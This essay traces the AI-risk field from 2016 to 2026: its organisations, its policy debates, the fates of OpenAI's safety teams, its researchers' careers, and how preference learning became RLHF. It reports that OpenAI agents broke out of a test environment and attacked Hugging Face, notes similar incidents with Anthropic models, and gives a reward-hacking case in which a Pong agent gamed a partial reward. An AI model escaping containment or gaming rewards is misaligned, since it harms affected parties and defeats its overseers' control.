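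80,000 Hours, a charity named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, advised people on how to do the most good with their careers. Its influence is even harder to measure, because a person who takes its advice and joins MIRI or DeepMind is visible only as a new employee of that organization. The donor didn't know how to evaluate 80,000 Hours or CFAR and left both out of the comparison.

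### CFAR changes direction

On 3 December 2016, CFAR (2016) announced that it would focus on people working to reduce existential risk, particularly from AI. It thought the difficulty of thinking well about a confusing subject hindered these efforts more than a shortage of supporters did. It planned to teach AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people with a serious interest in how reasoning works.

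Some readers welcomed CFAR's announcement, but others thought it would damage the teaching. They worried that staff who had already decided that AI risk was the most important cause might favour methods of reasoning that led to that conclusion, instead of letting students make up their own minds. One donor expected to stop giving for this reason. Someone who had enjoyed a CFAR workshop in May wrote that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, and that AI safety had "a huge image problem". CFAR replied that it would continue its general workshops, which also provided part of its income.

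Anna Salamon of CFAR objected to calling this a turn to AI safety. In comments on a page by Zolayvar (2016), she wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and admitted that she hadn't found a clear way to explain the difference.

Soares credited CFAR with several MIRI hires, at least one of whom MIRI would not otherwise have found. The donor pointed out that MIRI was by then short of money rather than candidates, so without CFAR it might have hired the next person on its list sooner. CFAR's contribution would then be the difference between the two researchers' work, which could be much less than one researcher's entire work.

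### Answering the White House

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held four workshops on AI, one of them on safety and control, and invited written submissions from anyone. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of 14 of the at least 149 submissions. MIRI chose them because they discussed safety or the long term, so they don't show what respondents in general thought.

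The organisations worried about existential risk mostly asked for research. Bostrom, for FHI, recommended four topics researchers could start on immediately: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and learning what people value. FLI wanted more funding for several research agendas, including MIRI's. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public money could help researchers deal with the problem early instead of reacting to serious failures. Soares, for MIRI, recommended that developers cooperate to discourage a race. He opposed broad regulation because experts were very uncertain and AI could do a lot of good in the near future.

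The professional associations were sceptical. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, said that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that false perceptions of a threat should not hold back research. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought superhuman AI was decades away and might never happen. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI because it thought they rested on the idea that machines could become conscious, though Soares explicitly said this was not the worry.

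Some sceptics of superintelligence were still open to regulation. Smith wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. On this point AAAI was more open to government intervention than MIRI.

The government's October report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016), concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended that the government in either case deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research.

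This reasoning works well for research on a problem like reward hacking, which affects both present and future systems. It works less well for openness, because Bostrom had argued that publishing everything might be right in 2016 and wrong shortly before superintelligence. The officials also agreed with a view they attributed to private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Yet they cited a survey in which half the researchers thought it at least 50% likely by 2040, which was 24 years away. Anyone who gives even odds by 2040 must also see some chance of it arriving considerably earlier.

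Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin complained that White House officials had underestimated AI by reporting a comparison with advances in mobile computing. In Hibbard (2016), *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he instead compared AI with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials had wanted to avoid alarming people.

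MIRI was much happier and called the result "very promising". The officials had discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited an older MIRI paper on forecasting, but not MIRI's submission, so it is hard to tell whether the submission made any difference. The government's next report, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), was about jobs.

President Obama took a similar position in an interview with *Wired*. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off, but saw some prudence in choosing benchmarks that would show it was getting closer. Researchers had suggested several to officials, including a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person and an algorithm that could apply what it learned in one area to many new ones.

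### Parliament, engineers and companies

FHI's evidence had a more traceable result in Britain. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave written and oral evidence to the House of Commons science and technology committee in April and May. In October the committee recommended a standing commission on AI and cited a submission from FHI and the Global Priorities Project in support. According to FHI, the government announced in January 2017 that it intended to create such a commission. The citation is good evidence that the committee paid attention to FHI. But many other people gave evidence, and a commission on AI in general might not spend much time on extinction.

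The IEEE, a large professional association of engineers, had begun an initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems. MIRI reported in its review of the year that its chief operating officer co-chaired the initiative's committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. FHI also helped with the initiative's recommendations. Through membership, both institutes could influence professional standards without asking for a law.

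In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, an organization meant to develop good practice and explain AI to the public. It covered safety as well as fairness, transparency and privacy, and it did not restrict what its members could build.

### Would lobbying backfire?

The donor thought trying to influence governments directly was a mistake. Officials generally make policy on technical subjects by consulting experts and industry, so they wouldn't make useful rules until leading machine-learning researchers agreed the rules were needed. Campaigning for rules too early might also make that agreement less likely. AI researchers might come to see safety advocates the way they saw ignorant opponents of genetically modified food or nuclear power, and the subject could become as polarised as climate change. Researchers who resented a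 safety law as a burden might also be less willing to take extra precautions voluntarily, which would be especially bad if the law didn't work.

The donor acknowledged that economic theory supports the opposite view. A company that builds dangerous AI imposes a risk on everyone else, and economists usually recommend taxes or legal liability for such harm. If the harm is irreversible, there is a case for regulating in advance. The donor also mentioned nuclear power as an exception, since scientists accepted strict rules there, but noted that many of the people who first raised the alarm were scientists themselves.

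This is a stronger argument against demanding regulation than against talking to governments. The White House and the Commons committee had asked for evidence, and MIRI and FHI gave it without proposing restrictive laws. If they had stayed away, officials would have heard about superintelligence mainly from people who dismissed it. Waiting for agreement is also risky if agreement comes only after a serious accident.

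FLI had one apparent success with open campaigning. In 2015 it published another open letter, on autonomous weapons, and it believed the letter had contributed to a United Nations decision to set up a group of governmental experts on the subject. But many AI researchers had signed that letter, so the case fits the donor's view that expert support has to come first.

### Etzioni's poll

The dispute over what experts believed became public on 20 September 2016, when Oren Etzioni published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. Etzioni, who had praised *Concrete Problems* a few months earlier, objected that Bostrom relied on surveys of the wrong people, and offered a survey of his own.

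AAAI had sent it in March to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied:

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
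| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, 92.5% of respondents did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and he concluded that few experts considered it a threat.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni's survey had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was worried, although he was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change dangers that are decades away. Bostrom's argument also did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. He had written that his book did not assume a breakthrough was near, and he thought the dates in his own survey were too early.

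The form of the question makes the poll even less informative. A Fellow who thought there was a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 50% chance within 60 would presumably tick "more than 25 years". The poll doesn't distinguish this person from someone who was sure it would take centuries, even though a 20% chance of something so dangerous would be a good reason to start work.

The answers didn't conflict with Bostrom's survey either. More than half of his respondents had put the date for a 50% chance of even human-level AI more than 25 years away, so most of them would probably have given Etzioni the same answer as Russell. The poll supports a narrower claim, that few senior AI researchers expected superintelligence soon, which was a useful correction to some newspaper stories.

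Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half the respondents in Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. But that figure combines "on balance bad" with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", so it doesn't show how many respondents feared extinction.

Etzioni had also complained that pessimists overlooked AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. They added that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example is a fair reply to anyone who treats expert doubt as proof, though it doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong.

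Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" about the rest. The magazine later changed its headline to the milder "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

The two sides disagreed less than the headlines implied. Etzioni told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He later proposed warning signs that general AI was near, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, according to a reader's notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. In practice, he and Russell disagreed about whether to wait for such signs before doing much. Russell thought the problem might take longer to solve than the warning would allow.

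### The Stanford panel

Etzioni also belonged to a 17-person panel that published its findings the same month. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), was the first from a Stanford project meant to assess AI periodically for a century. The report covered eight areas of city life (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*).

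The panel found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It observed that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own. It recommended that governments acquire more technical expertise and that funders pay for more research on fairness, security, privacy and AI's effects on society.

This was a reasonable judgement for a study that looked about 14 years ahead. Bostrom could accept it without changing his view, because he had never claimed the threat was imminent. Readers could easily think it also applied to the long-term risk, which the panel hadn't examined in as much depth.

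### Did the long term distract from the present?

Some critics cared more about what the discussion of superintelligence left out than about whether superintelligence was possible. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied discrimination by automated systems, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that fears of superintelligence distracted from harms AI was already causing. Biased software could affect who got a job or how the police treated someone, and few of those it harmed were among those warning about machines taking over.

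The usual answer was that the two kinds of work help each other. Some research, such as Dietterich's on unexpected situations, could serve both purposes, and Google recommended *Concrete Problems* and research on bias together in its submission to the White House. But the overlap is incomplete, because making a program pursue its operator's goal more reliably doesn't help people the operator wants to treat unfairly.

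A second answer was that the field was too small to take much from anyone, since it spent less in 2016 than Open Philanthropy alone gave to criminal justice reform. But Crawford's complaint was about attention, and the field drew a fair amount of it. FHI counted about 2,500 media mentions of itself that year. It is unknown whether those stories displaced coverage of biased software or made editors more interested in AI's dangers generally.

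### Asilomar

FLI invited several of the critics to its next conference, at Asilomar in California from 3 to 8 January 2017. CSER (2017) described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting, and about 160 people came, twice as many as in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists Etzioni, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor from the Stanford panel, alongside Bostrom, Altman, Amodei and Bengio. United Nations officials and IBM executives also attended.

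The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. FLI included only principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported. The principles dealt with the long term much more directly than the 2015 open letter had. One calls for efforts to reduce catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another calls for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

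None of this was binding. Sceptics could also easily accept the principle on existential risk, because anyone who thought the expected impact was tiny could agree to it and do almost nothing. The principle mainly helped company researchers raise the subject at work, because they could now point to a statement that prominent colleagues had endorsed.

### A narrow field

Crawford had also written that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, who might worry about it because they had less to fear from existing systems. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, developed the point in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's most influential approach relied on moral views that most people don't share. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic control over the policies it recommended.

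*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes overlapping communities, built around effective altruism and existential risk, that sustained themselves through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Several of these practices were in use by 2016. A student might discover the subject on LessWrong, get advice from 80,000 Hours, attend a CFAR workshop and then apply to MIRI, meeting many of the same people at each stage.

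Researchers' social backgrounds matter more for judgements that nobody can test, such as how probable extinction is or how much future generations should count, than for a proof about off switches, whose correctness doesn't depend on them. Agreement on those judgements is weaker evidence if people joined the field because they already agreed. FLI's grants and conferences partly offset this selection by involving established computer scientists with other interests, but they brought in few people from the groups that Crawford thought AI was already harming.

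## What became of the organisations and people of 2016?

Fourteen organisations and company teams did most of the work on existential risk from AI in 2016. Ten years later, FHI and the Global Priorities Project no longer existed. The other twelve continued in some form, though several had new names or did very different work.

| Organisation | Around 2016 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Mathematics of idealised agents | Campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, with a 2026 budget of about $8 million |
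| FHI | AI strategy, safety and other large questions | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| CHAI | New Berkeley centre for machines that learn people's objectives | Still at Berkeley under Russell in 2025 |
| FLI | Research grants, conferences and open letters | Mostly campaigns and policy work in 2026, with some grants |
| CSER | Workshops on catastrophic risks | Part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023 |
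| Leverhulme Centre | New Cambridge centre for AI's effects in general | Part of the same institute since 2023 |
| GCRI | Fault trees and other risk analysis | Still a very small group in 2025 |
| AI Impacts | Forecasting and expert surveys | Published its latest survey in September 2026 |
| Global Priorities Project | Policy on catastrophes in general | Inactive since about 2017 |
| Foundational Research Institute | Preventing futures with vast suffering | Renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, and seeking money to expand in 2026 |
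| CFAR | Rationality workshops | Resumed public workshops in late 2025 after several quiet years |
| Open Philanthropy | Largest new funder | Renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 |
| OpenAI's safety researchers | One or two people | Many more people, in teams that OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised |
| DeepMind's safety team | Three or four people, mostly new | Part of Google DeepMind since the merger with Google Brain in 2023 |

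The surviving organisations differ greatly in size. In its latest annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) asked donors for $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep a year's reserves. A single donor gave MIRI 25 times as much in 2026. Shortly before the review, the Center had changed leaders and turned to studying the "personas" that AI systems adopt and how those systems could bargain without leaving any party worse off.

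### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI kept growing for a few years after 2016. Dafoe moved from Yale to Oxford and founded the Centre for the Governance of AI there in 2018. The centre became independent of the university in 2021, and so survived FHI's closure in 2024.

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was part of the faculty, from hiring or raising money. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to FHI's closing statement. FHI closed in April 2024, after nineteen years, and Bostrom left Oxford. The freeze alone would probably have ended FHI eventually, because its researchers worked on fixed-term contracts funded by outside grants and it could not replace anyone who left.

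The staff blamed the faculty for the closure. In their statement, they complained of "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation" in his final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*. Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision" and credited the institute with "an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity", but gave no reason for it. The person who posted Oxford's statement in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down* called it a "non-statement".

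FHI's staff also accepted some of the blame. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, they conceded in the final report that the institute might have survived if it had put more effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty. A passage in the LessWrong discussion compares FHI to a colourful fish that outgrew its small hole in a reef and could either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

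In January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written to a mailing list in the 1990s. Some people outside Oxford suspected that this was another cause. It came too late to explain the freeze, but it may have made it harder for anyone to defend the institute.

The dates are undisputed, but almost everything known about the motives comes from one side. Sandberg warned readers that his report was neither unbiased nor complete. The faculty may have had ordinary complaints about management or money that it never made public.

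### MIRI stops trying to solve alignment in time

MIRI became more pessimistic for several years before it changed its work. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now expected AGI sooner than they had a year or two earlier, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. They were still far from certain, and the institute's combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

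MIRI began some exploratory research that year and planned to keep it private until at least late 2017. Its staff did not know whether the ideas would help people build AGI as well as make it safe, and they didn't want to shorten the time left to work on alignment. In 2018, according to Timelines, MIRI made secrecy the default for much of its research. That left less published research for donors who had struggled to judge MIRI's papers in 2016. In 2020, Open Philanthropy nonetheless gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to the institute up to then. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the private research had fallen short of its hopes.

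Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, became its chief executive in October 2023, and Soares became president. Bourgon explained the new strategy the following January in a post by MIRI (2024). He thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But officials and the public had become much more willing to discuss that danger since the release of ChatGPT, so an international agreement to stop developing advanced AI seemed a little less hopeless than before. MIRI would therefore probably put policy and communication ahead of research.

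According to a footnote to the post, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people more intelligent first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. In 2016 they had led an institute whose purpose was to solve alignment.

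In *Written statement* (2023), Bourgon told a US Senate forum in November 2023 that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Only five months later, the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as MIRI's top priority.

Most people who replied to Bourgon on the Effective Altruism Forum approved. One predicted that MIRI would win little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research. Another asked why an institute that wanted to persuade governments published its views on LessWrong instead of in journals or the press. Someone answered that academic publishing was far too slow, and that posts on such sites reached decision-makers surprisingly often.

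MIRI sought a much wider audience. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's technical governance team wrote a draft treaty to accompany it, and studied how governments could check that nobody was secretly using large numbers of AI chips. In 2016 Soares had advised the White House against broad regulation, so his politics had changed as much as his research.

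In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, over four times its spending in 2016. It planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, but most of that research was on governance. Only a small amount of technical alignment work continued.

The appeal raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. Soon afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's fortune had also funded Open Philanthropy's much smaller grant in 2016.

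It is hard to tell how much the campaign has achieved. MIRI wrote that members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. But no government has adopted the treaty, and MIRI acknowledged that it didn't know how far the interest would turn into action. In 2026 MIRI also started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and compiled Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation to answer the objection that China would never agree to stop.

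### OpenAI's safety teams

Amodei's small group at OpenAI grew after 2016, and he became the company's vice-president of research. He left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela, Olah, Jack Clark and several other former colleagues founded Anthropic, a rival company that they intended to be more careful. Amodei later said that continuing to argue with someone else's vision was unproductive and that carrying out one's own was better. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

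Leike came from DeepMind in 2021 to rebuild the alignment work. Since then, OpenAI has set up four prominent teams to deal with the dangers or purpose of advanced AI:

| Team | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people | Formed July 2023, dissolved May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Measuring catastrophic risks before release | Formed October 2023, reportedly disbanded July 2026, which OpenAI denies |
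| AGI Readiness | Assessing whether OpenAI and the world were prepared | Disbanded October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting all humanity | Formed September 2024, disbanded early 2026 |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, over four years. The team's leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both resigned within a year. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

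Brundage moved from FHI to OpenAI, where he became senior adviser on AGI readiness. When he resigned in October 2024, he warned that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* reported. OpenAI moved the rest of his team to other departments. It later did the same with the seven members of its Mission Alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam had left the company by August 2026.

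The Preparedness team's work was the closest to the worries of 2016. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, and AI that could copy or adapt itself without help among its subjects. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That month the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI put safety and research together under a new vice-president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026).

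In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other groups. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's new head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides describe much the same arrangement, with different senior staff responsible for different dangers, but disagree about whether to call it a team.

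Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defending the reorganisation as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This defence has some merit. Amodei had wanted safety researchers to work on real systems, and the people building a model can easily ignore a separate department. But a specialist in biology may not notice a danger that arises from a combination of abilities, and staff working to a product schedule may find it harder to object to a release. Outsiders can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks without knowing how many people work on safety and whose objections have stopped a release.

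That October there was a dispute over whether safety staff could speak freely, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the only reason his managers gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that they gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni thought OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, and he denied doing so. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces both accounts.

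OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" over sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company also said it would go ahead with plans to bring in outside safety assessors. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three researchers had warned that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from talking to outside investigators, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

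### The Future of Life Institute becomes a campaigner

FLI's early influence depended on asking for things that nearly everyone could support, as in the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles. It continued to make research grants after 2017. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars, far more than the whole field had spent in 2016.

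In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, FLI published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell, Bengio and Musk. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, and no leading company paused. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

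By late 2026 the home page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and a prominent "Take action" link. FLI classed three of the four recent projects featured there as communications, including a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". The fourth was an index rating AI companies on safety. Grantmaking was still one of FLI's four kinds of work, and FLI still described itself to search engines as "best known" for the Asilomar principles.

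After the shift, FLI could no longer play its old role. Hassabis and his co-founders could sign the 2015 letter because signing it required nothing of DeepMind. A call for a pause forces a company's leaders either to stop their main business or to oppose FLI in public. The donor who reviewed the field in 2016 had feared this kind of division. But a statement that every developer can sign lets them all carry on as before, and by 2023 FLI's leaders thought there was much less time left for persuasion.

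### Where the people went

Twelve of the people who were prominent in 2016 can stand for the different groups:

| Person | In 2016 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain, then OpenAI | Left OpenAI in 2020, chief executive of Anthropic since 2021 |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI from 2018, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley student, OpenAI intern | OpenAI 2017–2021, US government 2024–2026, leads the Alignment Research Center |
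| Jan Leike | FHI, then DeepMind | OpenAI 2021–2024, then Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford student | Berkeley professor from 2019, co-founded the non-profit Transluce in 2024 |
| Owain Evans | FHI | Directing Truthful AI, a Berkeley non-profit, by 2025 |
| Allan Dafoe | Yale | Oxford from 2018, DeepMind from 2021 |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI 2018–2024, launched a non-profit for auditing AI companies in January 2026 |
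| Victoria Krakovna | FLI, then DeepMind | Stayed at DeepMind |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI's board 2017–2021, Anthropic from January 2025 |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Stayed at Berkeley |
| Andrew Critch | MIRI | CHAI from 2017, co-founded the start-up Encultured AI in 2022 |

Going by their latest main jobs, six people on the list are at companies that build the most advanced AI, four at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Four run non-profits that did not exist in 2016, and one of those four, Steinhardt, is also a Berkeley professor. Russell is at a university, and Critch has his own small company. Nobody on the list now works mainly for a government, but Christiano spent two years as head of safety at the main US agency for AI and still advises it.

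At the start of 2016, only Amodei and Olah worked at such a company. At least eight of the twelve have since worked at one. Five of those eight worked at OpenAI, and all five left.

These people are on the list because they were, or became, well known. Someone who started a large AI company is easier to trace than someone who quietly returned to ordinary computer science, so the list's proportions can't be applied to everyone who worked on the risk in 2016. Most of the professors with FLI grants, for instance, already had secure university posts and little reason to leave.

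### Influence, or help with the race?

One view is that these researchers moved to where they could do the most good, among the people building advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for its 2017 grant to OpenAI. By the 2020s, no university could afford to train models as large as the companies'. Company staff can also tell outsiders things they would otherwise never learn. Korbak, the person at OpenAI who dealt with METR's auditors, wrote that they had revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

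The opposite view is that they helped start the race they had warned about. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers, as a way of making AI do what people want. Rob Wiblin called it "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible" in his introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. ChatGPT then drew far more money and competition into AI, although it also created the public concern that gave MIRI some hope of a treaty.

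Anthropic is the hardest case to judge. Its founders argued that if others were going to build powerful AI anyway, a careful company should be among the leaders. Altman had made a similar argument about Google when he proposed OpenAI in 2015. But Bostrom's warning about having more teams near the front applies to careful companies too, and Anthropic has become a very strong competitor. In August 2026, Calcalist reported that its annualised revenue was higher than OpenAI's, and that its models had also been involved in incidents resembling the attack on Hugging Face.

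Nobody can know what would have happened if these researchers had not joined the companies. The companies might have built equally capable systems with fewer precautions, or taken a few years longer to build them. But the departures from OpenAI count against the more optimistic version of the first view, that having safety researchers on staff is enough. Leike and Brundage had senior positions and direct access to the leadership, and both concluded they could do more elsewhere.

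Christiano has returned to OpenAI as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, though not as an employee. He also sits on the foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. In his 2026 lectures, speaking only for himself, he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and argued that they should probably slow down now.

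## Which of the 2016 research programmes lasted?

Learning from human preferences had by far the most practical success of the 2016 research programmes, and companies now use it to train most leading language models. All the others still had researchers in 2026, but none had solved its original problem.

| Programme | Active in 2026? | In released systems? | Original problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
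| Learning from human preferences | Yes | Yes, in most leading language models | Partly |
| Preventing reward hacking | Yes | Partial safeguards | No |
| Amplification and debate | Yes | AI judges are common, but debate is experimental | No |
| Assistance games | Yes, on a small scale | No known use | No |
| Corrigibility | Yes | No reliable method | No |
| Agent foundations | Yes, on a small scale | No known use | No |
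| Interpretability | Yes, on a large scale | Limited use | No |

### Learning from human preferences

In 2016 most research on machines that learn what people want used small theoretical examples. The following June, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to do it with deep learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to do things that people could recognise but couldn't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Three processes ran at the same time:

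1. The agent practised, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward. A second neural network, the reward model, supplied the reward.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.
3. The researchers trained the reward model to predict these choices.

An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. The reward model did most of the scoring, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

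The researchers assumed that people usually prefer the clip with more total reward. If the reward model gives the first clip a total of A and the second a total of B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e^A / (e^A + e^B).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings predict the results of games in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable.

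The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Q*bert.

The researchers also tried collecting all the feedback at the start of training. An agent trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the agent optimised for that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

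### From backflips to chatbots

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. A model with further training gave only Bush's name and dates in office.

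OpenAI began to use preference learning on language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The model first learned to imitate about 10,000 examples of good answers. People then compared pairs of its answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score well on the reward model. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Anthropic, Meta and others also adopted the technique.

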